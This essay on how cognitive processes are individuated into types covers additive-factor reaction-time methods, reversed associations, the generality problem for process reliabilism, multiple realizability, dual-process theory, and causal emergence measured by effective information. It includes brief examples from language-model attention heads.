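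Brain recordings can separate processes that take a fraction of a second. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, describes work by Osman and colleagues in which people saw a letter or a digit on the left or right of a screen. The side indicated which hand to use, and the category indicated whether to respond. When someone prepares to move one hand, the part of the motor cortex that controls it becomes more active than the part that controls the other hand, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the difference. The person has selected a hand by the time this difference appears, and has decided whether to respond by the time the recordings for "respond" and "don't respond" trials diverge.

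In one experiment, people sometimes had to use the hand on the opposite side from the stimulus. This delayed the selection of a hand by 121 ± 17 ms but the decision to go ahead by only 3.3 ± 8.8 ms. In another, the letters and digits sometimes looked alike, which delayed the decision by 43 ± 14 ms but the selection by only 2.5 ± 5.0 ms. The two processes seem to run in parallel, since slowing the selection hardly delayed the decision. Sternberg is cautious about the near-zero effects because, with only six people, the true effect behind the 2.5 ms could be as large as 15 ms.

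### Adding up reaction times

Often the only measure is the total reaction time, which is composite. To learn anything from it, the experimenter needs a rule for how the parts combine. If A and B are successive stages, so that B starts when A has finished, their durations add:

$$RT = T_A(F) + T_B(G)$$

Suppose people take 400 ms to respond to a digit, blurring the digit (F) adds 50 ms, and asking for an awkward response (G) adds 80 ms. If F slows only process A and G slows only process B, doing both should produce a response time of 400 + 50 + 80 = 530 ms.

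| | Easy response | Awkward response |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear digit** | 400 ms | 480 ms |
| **Blurred digit** | 450 ms | 530 ms if the stages are separate |

If people take 560 ms instead, blurring adds 80 ms when the response is awkward and 50 ms when it is easy. This interaction suggests that both factors affect at least one stage in common. It doesn't prove this, because the prediction also depended on the stages occurring one after another, and that assumption may be the false one. This procedure is the additive-factor method, which Sternberg has been developing since the 1960s.

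Smulders and colleagues used it alongside brain recordings. Fourteen people responded to a digit with the left or right hand. Making the digit harder to see added 34 ms to their reaction times, and requiring three keystrokes instead of one added 25 ms. The interaction was only 2 ± 5 ms. The researchers used the recordings to divide each reaction time at the moment the motor cortex began to favour one hand. The degraded digit lengthened the first interval by 34 ± 6 ms and the second by 1 ± 8 ms. The extra keystrokes lengthened the second interval by 21 ± 7 ms and the first by 4 ± 8 ms. So the pure measures (the two intervals) support the same division as the composite measure (total reaction time).

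The experimenter needs some view about grain before choosing the factors, though. Sternberg requires that a factor change how an operation runs without adding, removing or replacing operations. Asking for three keystrokes instead of one meets this requirement if preparing a response is a single operation, but not if a separate operation prepares each keystroke. Sternberg recommends using factors with more than two levels as a check, and regrets that neither of these brain studies did so.

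### Separating tasks and separating steps

A more popular approach compares different tasks. Merabet and colleagues asked people to feel patterns of raised dots and rate either how rough the patterns felt or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic stimulation of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, made the roughness ratings less sensitive but had a negligible effect on the distance ratings. Stimulation of the occipital cortex, best known for its role in vision, did the reverse. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

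Each task plausibly has several steps. A person has to move the fingers over the dots, form an impression of the pattern, pick out its roughness or spacing, and turn that into a number. The tasks might differ at any of these steps, so the result doesn't establish that there are two modules. If we assume that they differ only at the third step, we can conclude that picking out roughness and picking out spacing depend on different brain regions. But the experiment doesn't test that assumption, or show that either task has separable steps.

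This is why Sternberg distinguishes dissociating tasks from dissociating subprocesses. A dissociation between tasks is evidence that two processes differ somewhere, which helps show whether they are of the same type. To find out which subprocesses make up one of them, an experimenter has to change parts of that process while the person keeps doing the same task.

### One measure is not enough

Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, doubts that additive reaction times reveal how many modules there are, even within a single task. Part of his argument is that a reaction time of 530 ms doesn't imply two separate stages, even though two separate stages predict it. Suppose a single process does the whole job, and its duration depends only on the overall difficulty. If blurring adds 50 units of difficulty, the awkward response adds 80, and each unit takes a millisecond, then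 together they add 130 ms and the total is again 530 ms.

Interactions are no more decisive, because they depend on the scale of measurement. In the invented example, 560 ms is a clear interaction if we measure time. If we instead measure speed, in responses per second, additive effects would give about 554 ms, so the interaction almost disappears. Usually nobody knows which scale is right for a mental process. Henson assumes only that measures are monotonic, meaning that they always go up, or always go down, as the output of the underlying process increases. If a process can respond non-linearly to its inputs, it can even produce a crossover on its own, in which blurring slows people down when the response is easy and speeds them up when it is awkward.

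Henson is right that additivity can't establish the number of modules by itself. Sternberg doesn't say that it can. He treats any single application of his methods as tentative, with its strength depending on how weak the alternative explanations are. A single process could combine blur and awkwardness into one quantity and then take time in exact proportion to it, but we would want some reason to believe in such a process. It is particularly hard to believe in for Smulders and colleagues' task, where a second kind of measurement divides the time in the same way.

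### When two measures part company

Better evidence comes from comparing two measures and looking for the crucial pattern, which Dunn and Kirsner (1988) called a reversed association. Suppose people take a test after no coffee, one cup or four cups. Their speed rises from 10 to 12 to 14 answers a minute, while their accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and then falls to 65%. The two measures rise together between no coffee and one cup, but move in opposite directions between one cup and four.

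A single quantity, such as alertness, can't explain both results if speed and accuracy each vary monotonically with it. Speed changed in the same direction at both steps, so alertness must have either risen at both or fallen at both. Accuracy would then also have to move in one direction throughout, and it doesn't. So coffee must affect at least two things. The argument holds whatever scales the two measures use. Henson had earlier applied it to the dispute over whether recognition memory involves one process or two.

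Henson also accepts evidence from two factors that selectively affect two measures, which is Sternberg's pattern for pure measures. But Henson's reasoning shows why every combination of the factors is worth testing. Roberts never tested his rats with food that was both late and rare. Sternberg says that pure measures don't strictly require this test, but without it, a single underlying quantity could still explain the results. When early food goes from rare to frequent, the pressing rate rises and the peak time stays the same. When frequent food goes from early to late, the rate stays the same and the peak comes later. Since neither measure reverses direction across these conditions, a single quantity could drive both if each measure were insensitive to it over part of that quantity's range. Separate modules predict that late and rare food will produce a later peak but a lower rate than early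 and frequent food. No single quantity could produce that result together with the others.

Smulders and colleagues tested all four combinations, and their average effects imply the sort of pattern that a single process can't explain. Going from a clear digit with three keystrokes to a degraded digit with one made the first interval about 30 ms longer and the second about 20 ms shorter. Going from a clear digit with one keystroke to a degraded digit with three made both intervals longer. The 20 ms figure is not very secure, because the study had only 14 participants.

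Reversed associations have limits too. Henson reports that few brain-imaging studies have found clear ones, and even a clear one may not show where the two processes are. Suppose two brain regions carry out the same process, but each receives its input from a different earlier region, and the earlier regions respond differently to the stimulus. The activity of the later regions can then show a reversed association, which implies only that there are at least two processes somewhere in the later regions or before them. If the later regions also send signals back, the two processes could be anywhere in the network.

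### Separate parts of one process

Two parts can pass Sternberg's test and still belong to one larger process. A rat's clock and its control of pressing can be changed separately, but both are parts of pressing a lever for food. Either part may also divide further, since a module may itself consist of modules. Roberts found that he could also change the width of the rise and fall, relative to the time of its peak, without changing the peak's time or height, which suggests a third part. People can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether to count one process or three.

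Experimenters can't always find the parts of a process by dividing it in two and then dividing the halves, because the evidence may support a division into three but none into two. Sternberg describes such a case. A process has three parts, A, B and C. One factor affects A and B, another affects B and C, and a third affects A and C. For any two parts, one factor changes the first but not the second, and another changes the second but not the first, so all three are distinct. But if we group A and B together, every factor that affects C also affects the group, so we can't show that C is distinct from the group. The same is true if we group any other pair.

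The division can even change while the process is under way. Kounios recorded scalp voltages while people classified spoken words. The voltages depended on a word's relatedness to an earlier word and on whether that earlier word had been repeated. These two effects interacted substantially between 400 and 600 ms after the word, but between 600 and 800 ms they added up, as they should if two separate processes were responsible.

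In some cases, no further data would settle whether there is one process or two. Henson discusses an example from Page about a part of the cortex where neurons at each place respond most strongly to a particular pitch. If we record from a place tuned to a middle pitch and another tuned to a high pitch, both respond more to a middle tone than to a low one. But from the middle tone to a high one, the response falls at the first place and rises at the second, which is a reversed association. Henson says there are two modules if we describe each place by the pitch it detects, and one if we describe the whole area as coding pitch. Two people could agree about how every neuron there responds and still disagree about whether detecting a middle pitch and detecting a high one are the same kind of process.

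## When do two processes count as the same type?

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, need to settle this sort of disagreement because one of their most widely discussed theories, process reliabilism, depends on how processes divide into types. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. On this view, careful observation justifies beliefs because it usually gets things right, while wishful thinking doesn't justify a belief even when the belief happens to be true.

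### One belief, many types

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is plainly justified. But the chain of events from the light in her eyes to the belief happened only once, so it has no tendency to get things right or wrong. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this chain belongs to many types. It was a case of seeing, of judging a tree's species by its leaves, and of judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window. Seeing is fairly reliable, judging by leaf shape may be more reliable, and identifying trees behind solid obstructions is usually very unreliable. Reliabilists have to specify which type determines whether Smith's belief is justified, and the difficulty of doing so is the generality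 problem.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, because anyone can pick types case by case to fit a verdict already reached. Choosing types that way would be like explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, then looking at the winner to see which type was suitable. The reliability of each type must also roughly match how justified the resulting beliefs are. Finally, the solution must not covertly adopt a rival theory, for example by recognising only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

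A type can easily be too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the backyard, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. If the relevant type is "quick glance", the two beliefs are equally justified. Feldman called this the no-distinction problem in 1985. He also described the opposite mistake, the single-case problem, in which a type is so narrow that it has only one member. Such a type is completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether the belief is true, so every true belief is justified, including lucky guesses.

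A type can have many members and still be too narrow. Suppose a leaf has notches found only on elms. Smith recognises the tree because she knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he has decided that nine is the magic number for elms. If the type includes only processes that start from exactly this appearance and go through exactly these steps, Jones's method never fails, because only elms look like that. We can see what is wrong with his method only if the type also includes his attempts to identify other trees.

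### Three ways to multiply

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, proposes to take the grain from cognitive psychology, which already distinguishes processes for its own purposes. Lyons thinks that when psychologists argue about whether two tasks involve the same process, they are usually arguing about algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. His example is multiplication, which people and machines can do in several ways:

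| Algorithm | How it gets 23 × 4 | What affects its speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup table** | Find the entry for 23 and 4, and read off 92 | Not the size of the numbers |
| **Repeated addition** | Start at 0 and add 23 four times: 23, 46, 69, 92 | The size of the numbers |
| **Digit by digit** | 4 × 3 is 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 4 × 2 is 8, and the carried 1 makes 9 | The number of digits |

These algorithms all compute the same function, in that they pair the same inputs with the same outputs, but Lyons counts them as different processes. On his account, two token processes belong to the same psychological type if and only if they have the same complete algorithmic description. A complete description breaks every step into smaller steps until it reaches operations that the hardware performs directly.

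Psychologists seem to draw distinctions in this way. Many believe that people can read a word aloud either by looking up the whole word in memory or by converting its letters into sounds, and they treat these as two processes with roughly the same function. But nobody thinks that recognising a ukulele involves a different process from recognising a candle.

Algorithms alone are too coarse for epistemology, since a drunk person may reason by the same steps as a sober one, but less reliably. Lyons therefore adds parameters. A parameter is a psychological variable, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina, that affects processing according to a psychological law. Two tokens belong to the same *cognitive* type, the type that matters for justification, if and only if they have the same complete algorithm and the same parameter values. Smith's process was therefore something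 like the visual recognition of natural objects with a certain image contrast, image size and allocation of attention. The day of the week is not a parameter, because it does not appear in any psychological law. The window is not one either, unless the glass distorts what she sees.

This typing leaves Lyons little freedom to choose the verdicts he wants. Suppose someone "multiplies" by adding the two numbers together. She gets 2 × 2 right, but her belief is no more justified than her belief that 3 × 5 is 8, which seems correct. Other verdicts are harder to accept. Suppose people judge an argument valid if they search for a counterexample for a few tenths of a second and don't find one. Their process ignores the argument's logical form, so with the same parameter values, someone who accepts a fallacy is exactly as justified as someone who accepts a valid argument. The theory also implies that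 some hallucinations justify beliefs less well than ordinary sight does, even if the two feel identical, because they arise through a different algorithm. Lyons found this "initially appalling" and considered giving up the project. He now defends both results, which a theorist who picked types to suit his intuitions would be unlikely to reach.

A bigger worry is that many parameters vary continuously. Image contrast is never exactly the same twice, so almost every act of seeing could be the only one of its type. Lyons has two replies. The first is that reliability may depend on what a process would do in other cases, not on its actual record, just as a coin that is only ever flipped once need not be biased. This may rescue reliabilism, but it leaves nearly as many types as tokens. The second is to group a parameter's values into ranges, which gives fewer types, but someone has to decide how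 wide the ranges should be.

### How far back does a process go?

Lyons's theory covers what he calls horizontal individuation, the question of which beliefs are outputs of the same process. He sets aside vertical individuation, the question of how far back in time a process goes. When someone remembers the date of a battle, the process might have begun a moment ago, or years ago in a classroom.

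Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that a single belief can complete several overlapping processes of different lengths. He compares this to travelling from Michigan to visit a friend in New York. His last step completes a walk from the subway, a journey from the airport and a trip from Michigan. If he is good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at getting to airports on time, his arrival completes both a reliable process and an unreliable one.

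An unreliable process can consist of steps that are each reliable. Suppose a woman trusts an accurate gauge without any evidence that it is accurate. She sees that it reads 50, concludes that the pressure is 50, and then concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. Reading a gauge, believing an accurate gauge and drawing an obvious conclusion all seem reliable. But the whole sequence checks the gauge by trusting it, which is an unreliable way to check a gauge. Her final belief results from both a reliable step and an unreliable sequence, so reliabilism seems to imply that it is both justified and unjustified.

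Long arguments raise the same question because people can keep only a few steps in mind at a time. Lyons, in *Cognitive Processes for Epistemologists*, considers someone who makes a logical mistake early in a proof, forgets the details and reasons correctly from there. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz had held that her justification depends only on the steps she is now relying on and her impression that the earlier ones were sound. Lyons thinks the mistake still counts, since forgetting one's reasons shouldn't make a belief better justified.

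Horizontal individuation is the type grain problem as it applies to beliefs. Vertical individuation is part of the token grain problem, because it concerns where one particular process begins. In the language model, whether copying a name and copying a digit are the same kind of process is a horizontal question. Whether the copying of "Voss" began with the previous-token head's mark or only at the second "Mara" is a vertical one. (The token problem also has a part that neither term covers, namely which of the events happening at the same time belong to the process.)

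The two questions are hard to separate, however. Weatherson imagines believing an astrologer's prediction that Napoleon will win the 2013 presidential election, and deducing from it that there will be an election in 2013. Deducing an obvious consequence is normally reliable, but Weatherson suggests that this deduction belongs to a narrower type, deducing a consequence from a belief that an unreliable process produced. If he is right, one has to know what came before a step to know its type. In Guarino and Guizzardi's account of processes, the dependence goes the other way, since one has to know what kind of process something is to know which events belong to it.

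### Letting statistics choose the type

In 2004, James Beebe proposed a more mechanical way of finding the right type. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, explain his proposal and show what goes wrong with it.

Beebe begins much as Lyons does. All members of a type must solve the same information-processing problem, use the same algorithm and run on the same cognitive architecture, which is a system's set of basic mental capacities. These conditions can't exclude silly subtypes. If every case of a visual process meets them, so does every case that occurs on a Wednesday. Beebe therefore adds a statistical test. A factor $F$ is relevant to a type $T$ if

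$$P(\text{true belief} \mid T \text{ and } F) \neq P(\text{true belief} \mid T)$$

A type is homogeneous if no relevant factor divides it further. The broadest homogeneous type that contains the token determines justification.

Suppose a birdwatcher is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time in good light and 65% in poor light. Light is relevant, so we divide her identifications by light. If she is right equally often on Wednesdays and on other days, the day is irrelevant and we ignore it.

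Dutant and Olsson point out that we can divide her good-light identifications into those that produced true beliefs and those that produced false ones. The success rates of the two groups are 100% and 0%, not 95%, so the original type was not homogeneous. The same division works on any type that contains both true and false beliefs. Only types with a success rate of 100% or 0% are therefore homogeneous, which means that a belief is justified if and only if it is true. Beebe's proposal was meant to avoid types that are too broad, but it has the same problem as very narrow types.

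Ignoring small differences in reliability doesn't help. Any mixed type can be divided into an all-true part and an all-false part, and its reliability differs from that of at least one part by 50 percentage points or more. The division would therefore count as relevant unless we ignored differences that large.

A more promising repair is to ban factors that refer to the outcome. The philosopher Wesley Salmon included such a ban in the theory of probability that Beebe adapted, but Beebe left it out. Dutant and Olsson reply with an example in which Smith is less competent and calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She is right much more often when there are maples nearby. The factor "near maples" doesn't refer to whether her belief is true, so the ban allows it, and her careless method may count as reliable whenever she happens to be near maples. The statistical test measures how likely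 this particular belief is to be true, but reliabilists wanted to know how good her method is.

Lyons avoids this problem by requiring that parameters affect the processing itself. The truth of a belief doesn't affect how the process runs, and neither does a maple that is out of sight.

Beebe could instead restrict the types to natural kinds, roughly the kinds that appear in scientific laws, but different sciences classify the same process differently. Dutant and Olsson also argue that there may be no single broadest homogeneous type. Suppose the birdwatcher is always right if the bird is close or the light is good, and always wrong if the bird is far away in poor light. When she sees a close bird in good light, "close" and "good light" are both homogeneous types, and neither includes the other. This objection is weaker than it looks, because "close or in good light", if it counts as a type,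 is broader than both and just as homogeneous. Even if it doesn't count, both candidates are perfectly reliable, and Dutant and Olsson concede in a footnote that reliabilists could allow several relevant types if they are equally reliable. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what kind of process took place, because the statistics give no reason to prefer either type.

### Does "same algorithm" presuppose a grain?

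Lyons and Beebe both assume that each token process has a definite algorithm. Conee and Feldman had already criticized a similar assumption in the work of William Alston, who suggested that only one function actually operates when a person forms a belief. They compare belief formation to boiling a pot of water at sea level, which is a case of boiling water at sea-level pressure, of boiling water, and of boiling a liquid. Each of these types corresponds to a genuine physical regularity. Likewise, the same event in Smith's brain can be correctly described as mapping this leaf shape to the belief "maple" and as mapping various leaf shapes to "maple", "oak" or "elm".

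Lyons's requirement of a complete description is meant to block this. But the steps of an algorithm can be carried out in different ways. Digit-by-digit multiplication requires products of single digits, such as 7 × 8. One child remembers that this is 56, and another adds up eight sevens. A teacher would say that they use the same method, but under Lyons's rule they use different ones because their complete descriptions differ. If a third child also remembers the answer but retrieves it in a slightly different way, we have to decide whether retrieval is a basic operation or has steps of its own. A complete description stops at the hardware's basic operations, so whether two processes are the same type depends on which operations count as basic.

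One can also divide an algorithm by its inputs. A function is a set of input-output pairs, and any set with more than one member can be split. Recognising dogs would be one process and recognising cats another, purely because the inputs and outputs differ. To prevent this, Lyons proposes a condition he calls unitariness. Roughly, a mechanism computes a function as a unit if no part of the mechanism could compute part of the function by itself. If nobody could damage a brain's ability to recognise dogs without also damaging its ability to recognise cats, the two abilities don't involve separate algorithms.

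This is a good test, and it resembles Sternberg's criterion of separate modifiability. But it gives an odd result for one of Lyons's own examples. In a lookup table that stores each answer in its own place, erasing the entry for 7 × 8 leaves the entry for 6 × 9 intact. Part of the table can therefore compute part of the function, which suggests that looking up 7 × 8 and looking up 6 × 9 are different processes. Lyons could reply that the process is the act of looking things up, and that the entries are just data. That seems right, but it requires first dividing the system into a mechanism and its contents, and it isn't obvious where to draw that division in a brain.

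Algorithms can be combined as well as split. Dutant and Olsson ask why "follow procedure A or procedure B" shouldn't count as a single algorithm. If it does, all of vision might be one huge algorithm with many branches. Otherwise, we need a rule for telling one branching algorithm from two algorithms grouped under one name.

So "same algorithm" presupposes a grain. Lyons more or less accepts this, since he says that the types psychology recognises depend partly on how small a difference has to be before it can be left out of a psychological theory. His account still has content, because once psychologists have settled on a set of basic operations, there is a fact about whether two people use the same algorithm, and epistemologists can't adjust that fact to get the verdicts they want. But psychologists can't use the account to choose the basic operations.

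In the language model, too, if the same pair of attention heads copies names and digits, and switching off either head stops both kinds of copying, unitariness favours a single type. The separate heads for verbatim and fuzzy copying in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* favour two types. Both conclusions depend on first deciding to treat heads as the parts that can be damaged.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

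Philosophers have also argued about whether the grain used for mental types matches the grain used for brain types. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that very different brain states can realize the same mental state. A human and an octopus can both be hungry, although their brains have little in common. Many philosophers took this thesis, called multiple realizability, to show that mental types are not brain types and that psychologists can largely ignore the brain.

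Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, think multiple realizability looks plausible only because its defenders describe minds at a coarse grain and brains at a fine one. A hungry octopus and a hungry person look for different food in different ways, so they count as being in the same mental state only if we ignore many differences. If we ignored as much about their brains, they argue, we could match their brain states too. If we described their brains in detail, we should describe their hunger in detail as well, and then their mental states would also differ. With the same grain on each side, mental types and brain types should correspond one to one.

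Their evidence is that neuroscientists already use a fairly coarse grain. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of 47 areas of the human brain in the early twentieth century, studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys and expected the overall organisation to carry over to humans. Neuroscientists drew these boundaries based partly on what the areas do, not just on what their cells look like.

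In the blog post *What is "the grain problem"?*, Kenneth Aizawa objects that nobody has explained what "the same grain" means. The psychological series is clear enough, since human pain is a kind of mammalian pain, which is a kind of pain, but it is less clear what the matching series of brain types would be. In the comments, Pete Mandik suggests visual processing after the retina, then processing in one of the brain's visual pathways, then processing in a particular area of that pathway. Aizawa accepts that this is a series of kinds, but replies that it doesn't supply a type broad enough to cover both humans and octopuses. There is no common scale for checking whether "hunger" and "activity in this area" are equally coarse. One could adjust the brain types until they matched the mental ones, but the match would then only reflect the adjustment.

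Brodmann's method and its successors don't remove this worry. If researchers use psychological functions to help decide which areas count as the same type, we should expect areas of the same type to tend to have the same function. They might still perform that function in different ways.

The multiplication example suggests that the charge is only partly right. A machine that uses a lookup table and a machine that adds repeatedly both multiply. Bechtel and Mundale could say that we have described the task coarsely and the machines finely, and that "multiplying by lookup" and "multiplying by addition" would match the machines better. They would be right, but the finer descriptions only add types. Both machines still multiply, so the broad type still has more than one realization. Bechtel and Mundale are more convincing when they say that any claim of sameness needs a context. Human and octopus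 hunger may count as the same type when we want to explain why animals look for food, but not when we want to explain how they find it.

### One kind of thinking or two?

Dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into quick intuition and slow deliberation, is a useful test of these ideas. Lyons cites it as an example of a difference in algorithm. Someone who solves a logic problem by a quick hunch and someone who carefully applies the rules do roughly the same task by different steps. However, intuition as a whole is not a type in Lyons's strict sense, because it includes many algorithms. Recognising an angry face and knowing that 9 is more than 2 are both quick and effortless, but presumably involve different steps. Dual-process theorists make the coarser-grained claim that many narrow types fall into exactly two families.

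*The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen 2016) sets out two versions of this claim, which Richard Samuels distinguished in 2009. The dual-cluster thesis holds that the properties of mental processes come in two bundles. "Type 1" processes tend to be fast, unconscious, associative and evolutionarily old, while "Type 2" processes tend to be slow, conscious, rule-based and evolutionarily recent. The dual-systems thesis adds that each bundle has its own mechanism or set of mechanisms, which explains why its properties occur together. One can accept the first thesis without the second, just as people can know that certain symptoms occur together without knowing the cause.

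Samuels also raised what he called the crossover problem, which arises when a process has properties from both bundles. For example, people automatically judge the size of numbers written in Arabic numerals in about 200 milliseconds, but these numerals are far too recent for evolution to have equipped us to read them. Sorensen adds evidence that unconscious racial attitudes can follow rules. A few such cases would do little harm, but each one makes it less safe to predict that a process is associative because it is unconscious, and the types need to support such predictions to be useful. Sorensen suggests that the properties should go together at least 80% of the time, but concedes that the figure is arbitrary. Some of the correlations are also close to true by definition, such as the tendency of automatic processes to be fast.

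Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two leading dual-process theorists, responded by making the theory more modest. They now prefer to speak of "types" of processing instead of "systems", because "System 1" suggests a single device and they think many different devices carry out Type 1 processing. In 2013 they also reduced the long lists of properties to a couple of defining features. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that once triggered they run to completion without conscious guidance, and they don't need working memory, the small store that keeps information available while we think. Type 2 processes do need it, and they let people reason about imaginary situations. The other listed properties, such as speed, tend to accompany these features but don't define the types.

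This deals with most cases of crossover, because a process can now be recent in evolutionary terms and still be Type 1. But it doesn't explain what a type is, if it isn't a system. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf has described several ways the parts of a psychological model can relate to reality, and these suggest three answers. The two types might be rough sketches of two real mechanisms in the brain, groupings that treat activity scattered over many mechanisms as if it belonged to one thing, or useful fictions.

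The brain evidence doesn't favour two mechanisms. Some researchers link Type 1 processing to the default mode network, a group of brain regions that is active during routine behaviour. But parts of this network are also active when people reason towards a goal, which is supposed to be Type 2 processing. It is safe to treat the types as fictions, and Daniel Kahneman, who made "System 1" and "System 2" famous, offered them as a way to describe thinking, not to explain it. Most dual-process theorists, however, want an explanation. The remaining option is to treat each type as a group of mechanisms, but the same mechanisms could also be grouped into one type, or five.

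The defining features would determine the number of types only if they divided processes cleanly. Autonomy depends on what a person is doing, because people often ignore a stimulus that has nothing to do with their current task. A process may therefore run by itself in one experiment and not in another. Use of working memory seems to be a matter of degree, so researchers have to decide how much of it makes a process Type 2, and then give a reason to think that this threshold separates two types instead of marking a point on a scale. Sorensen prefers the Unimodel, a theory in which processes vary along continuous scales and hybrids are expected. There could still be two types if processes clustered at the two ends of a scale, but that would need separate evidence.

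Dewey has proposed a different dividing line, metacognitive control, by which people notice that their first answer may be wrong and switch to more careful reasoning. Control also comes in degrees, and people can exercise it without being aware of it. Psychologists may be able to define the switch precisely for one task at a time, and then test whether two processes explain people's answers better than one. A psychologist who succeeded with both a logic puzzle and a moral dilemma would have good evidence of two processes in each, but would still need a reason to say that deliberation in the puzzle and deliberation in the dilemma are the same type of process.

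## Can a formula pick out the right grain?

The methods described so far require someone to choose part of the grain. An experimenter has to decide where a worm's retreat begins, and a psychologist has to decide which mental operations are basic. Some researchers hope to remove this choice by calculating the grain from a system's dynamics, the rules by which each state leads to the next.

### Strong links and weak links

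Herbert Simon made an early proposal of this kind in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable if it divides into groups whose members interact strongly with each other but only weakly with members of other groups. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to a single temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ, and the whole building is equally warm after a few days. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it affects the others only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

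How many subsystems this gives depends on what counts as weak. Here are some invented rates of heat flow between four cubicles:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 50 | – | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | – | 10 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Suppose we put cubicles in the same subsystem if links above some cut-off connect them. A cut-off of 100 gives four subsystems, 20 gives three (A with B, C alone and D alone), 5 gives two, and 0.5 gives one.

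Simon knew that someone has to choose the cut-off, but he thought the choice was often easy in nature. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together are typically eight to ten times as strong as hydrogen bonds, so a wide range of cut-offs picks out the same molecules. The cut-off also corresponds roughly to a length of time, since weaker links take longer to have an effect. This makes the cut-off less arbitrary, but the building then has several subsystems if we care about this afternoon and only one if we care about next week. Anyone who sorts a neural network's weights into clusters faces a similar choice.

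### Scoring a description

Near-decomposability groups the parts of a system, but it doesn't settle how much detail to use in describing them. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed scoring every possible description of a system by its effective information and choosing the one with the highest score. Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) describes a family of examples of different sizes, including one with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system is equally likely to go to 1, 2 or 3 next, and once in state 4 it stays there.

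To calculate effective information, we imagine putting the system into each state equally often and ask how much the starting state tells us about the next one. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, their entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is 0 if the outcome is certain, 1 for a fair coin and 2 for four equally likely outcomes. Effective information is then

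$$EI = H(\text{next state}) - H(\text{next state} \mid \text{starting state})$$

The first term is our uncertainty if we don't know where the system started. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know, averaged over the starting states.

In the four-state system, all four next states are equally likely if we don't know the starting state, so the first term is 2 bits. If we know that the system started in 1, 2 or 3, three next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If it started in 4, no uncertainty remains. The average is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

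If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one state, A, the system has two states, A and 4, and never leaves the one it starts in. If we start it equally often in each, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher than the fine one, a result that Hoel and his co-authors call causal emergence.

The reason is easier to see if we split the score into factors. For a system with $n$ states,

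$$EI = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy})$$

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if the successors are spread evenly over all the states, and high if many states lead to the same few. In the example, degeneracy is 0 in both descriptions. Merging halves $\log_2 n$, from 2 to 1, but more than doubles determinism, from 0.41 to 1, so the score rises. A coarse description can also score higher in a system with no randomness, if merging removes degeneracy. Hoel describes a network of six deterministic logic gates that scores 2.43 bits at the finest grain and 3 bits at the best coarse one.

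Merging states 1 to 3 is coarse-graining, not composition, so the score is an answer to a type question.

### Is the gain real?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the gain comes from changing the starting odds between the two descriptions. If we start the system equally often in each of the four fine states, we start it in A three times out of four. With those odds, the merged description scores 0.81 bits, the same as the fine one. If we start it in A half the time, sharing that half equally among states 1 to 3, both descriptions score 1 bit. When the odds match, a coarse description can never score higher than a fine one, because anyone who knows the fine state can work out the coarse one.

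Hoel replies that the odds shouldn't match. To test whether a light switch controls a bulb, we compare "up" with "down", as in a randomised trial, without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that make it up. He also compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code, which sends messages reliably through a noisy channel by using only some of the possible signals.

The light-switch reply gives a good reason to use equal odds when studying switches. It doesn't show that the coarse description is more informative than the fine one, since the two scores describe different experiments. Despite Aaronson's objection, the formula can still tell a good coarse description from a bad one of the same size, even if it can't show that either is better than the full detail. With matching odds, merging 1, 2 and 3 loses no information about what the coarse state will be or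 how it came about, while other mergers lose a lot. For example, pairing 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 also gives two states, but it scores only 0.08 bits.

Another problem is that Hoel's formula can merge states that behave differently. In another of his examples, it merges seven states with different sets of probable successors into one, because doing so raises the score from 0.81 bits to 1. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, compare this to measuring total cholesterol. If the two main kinds of cholesterol had opposite effects on heart disease, the effect of raising the total would depend on the mixture. Hoel's formula gives a definite answer by assuming an equal mixture, but nothing about the patient justifies that assumption.

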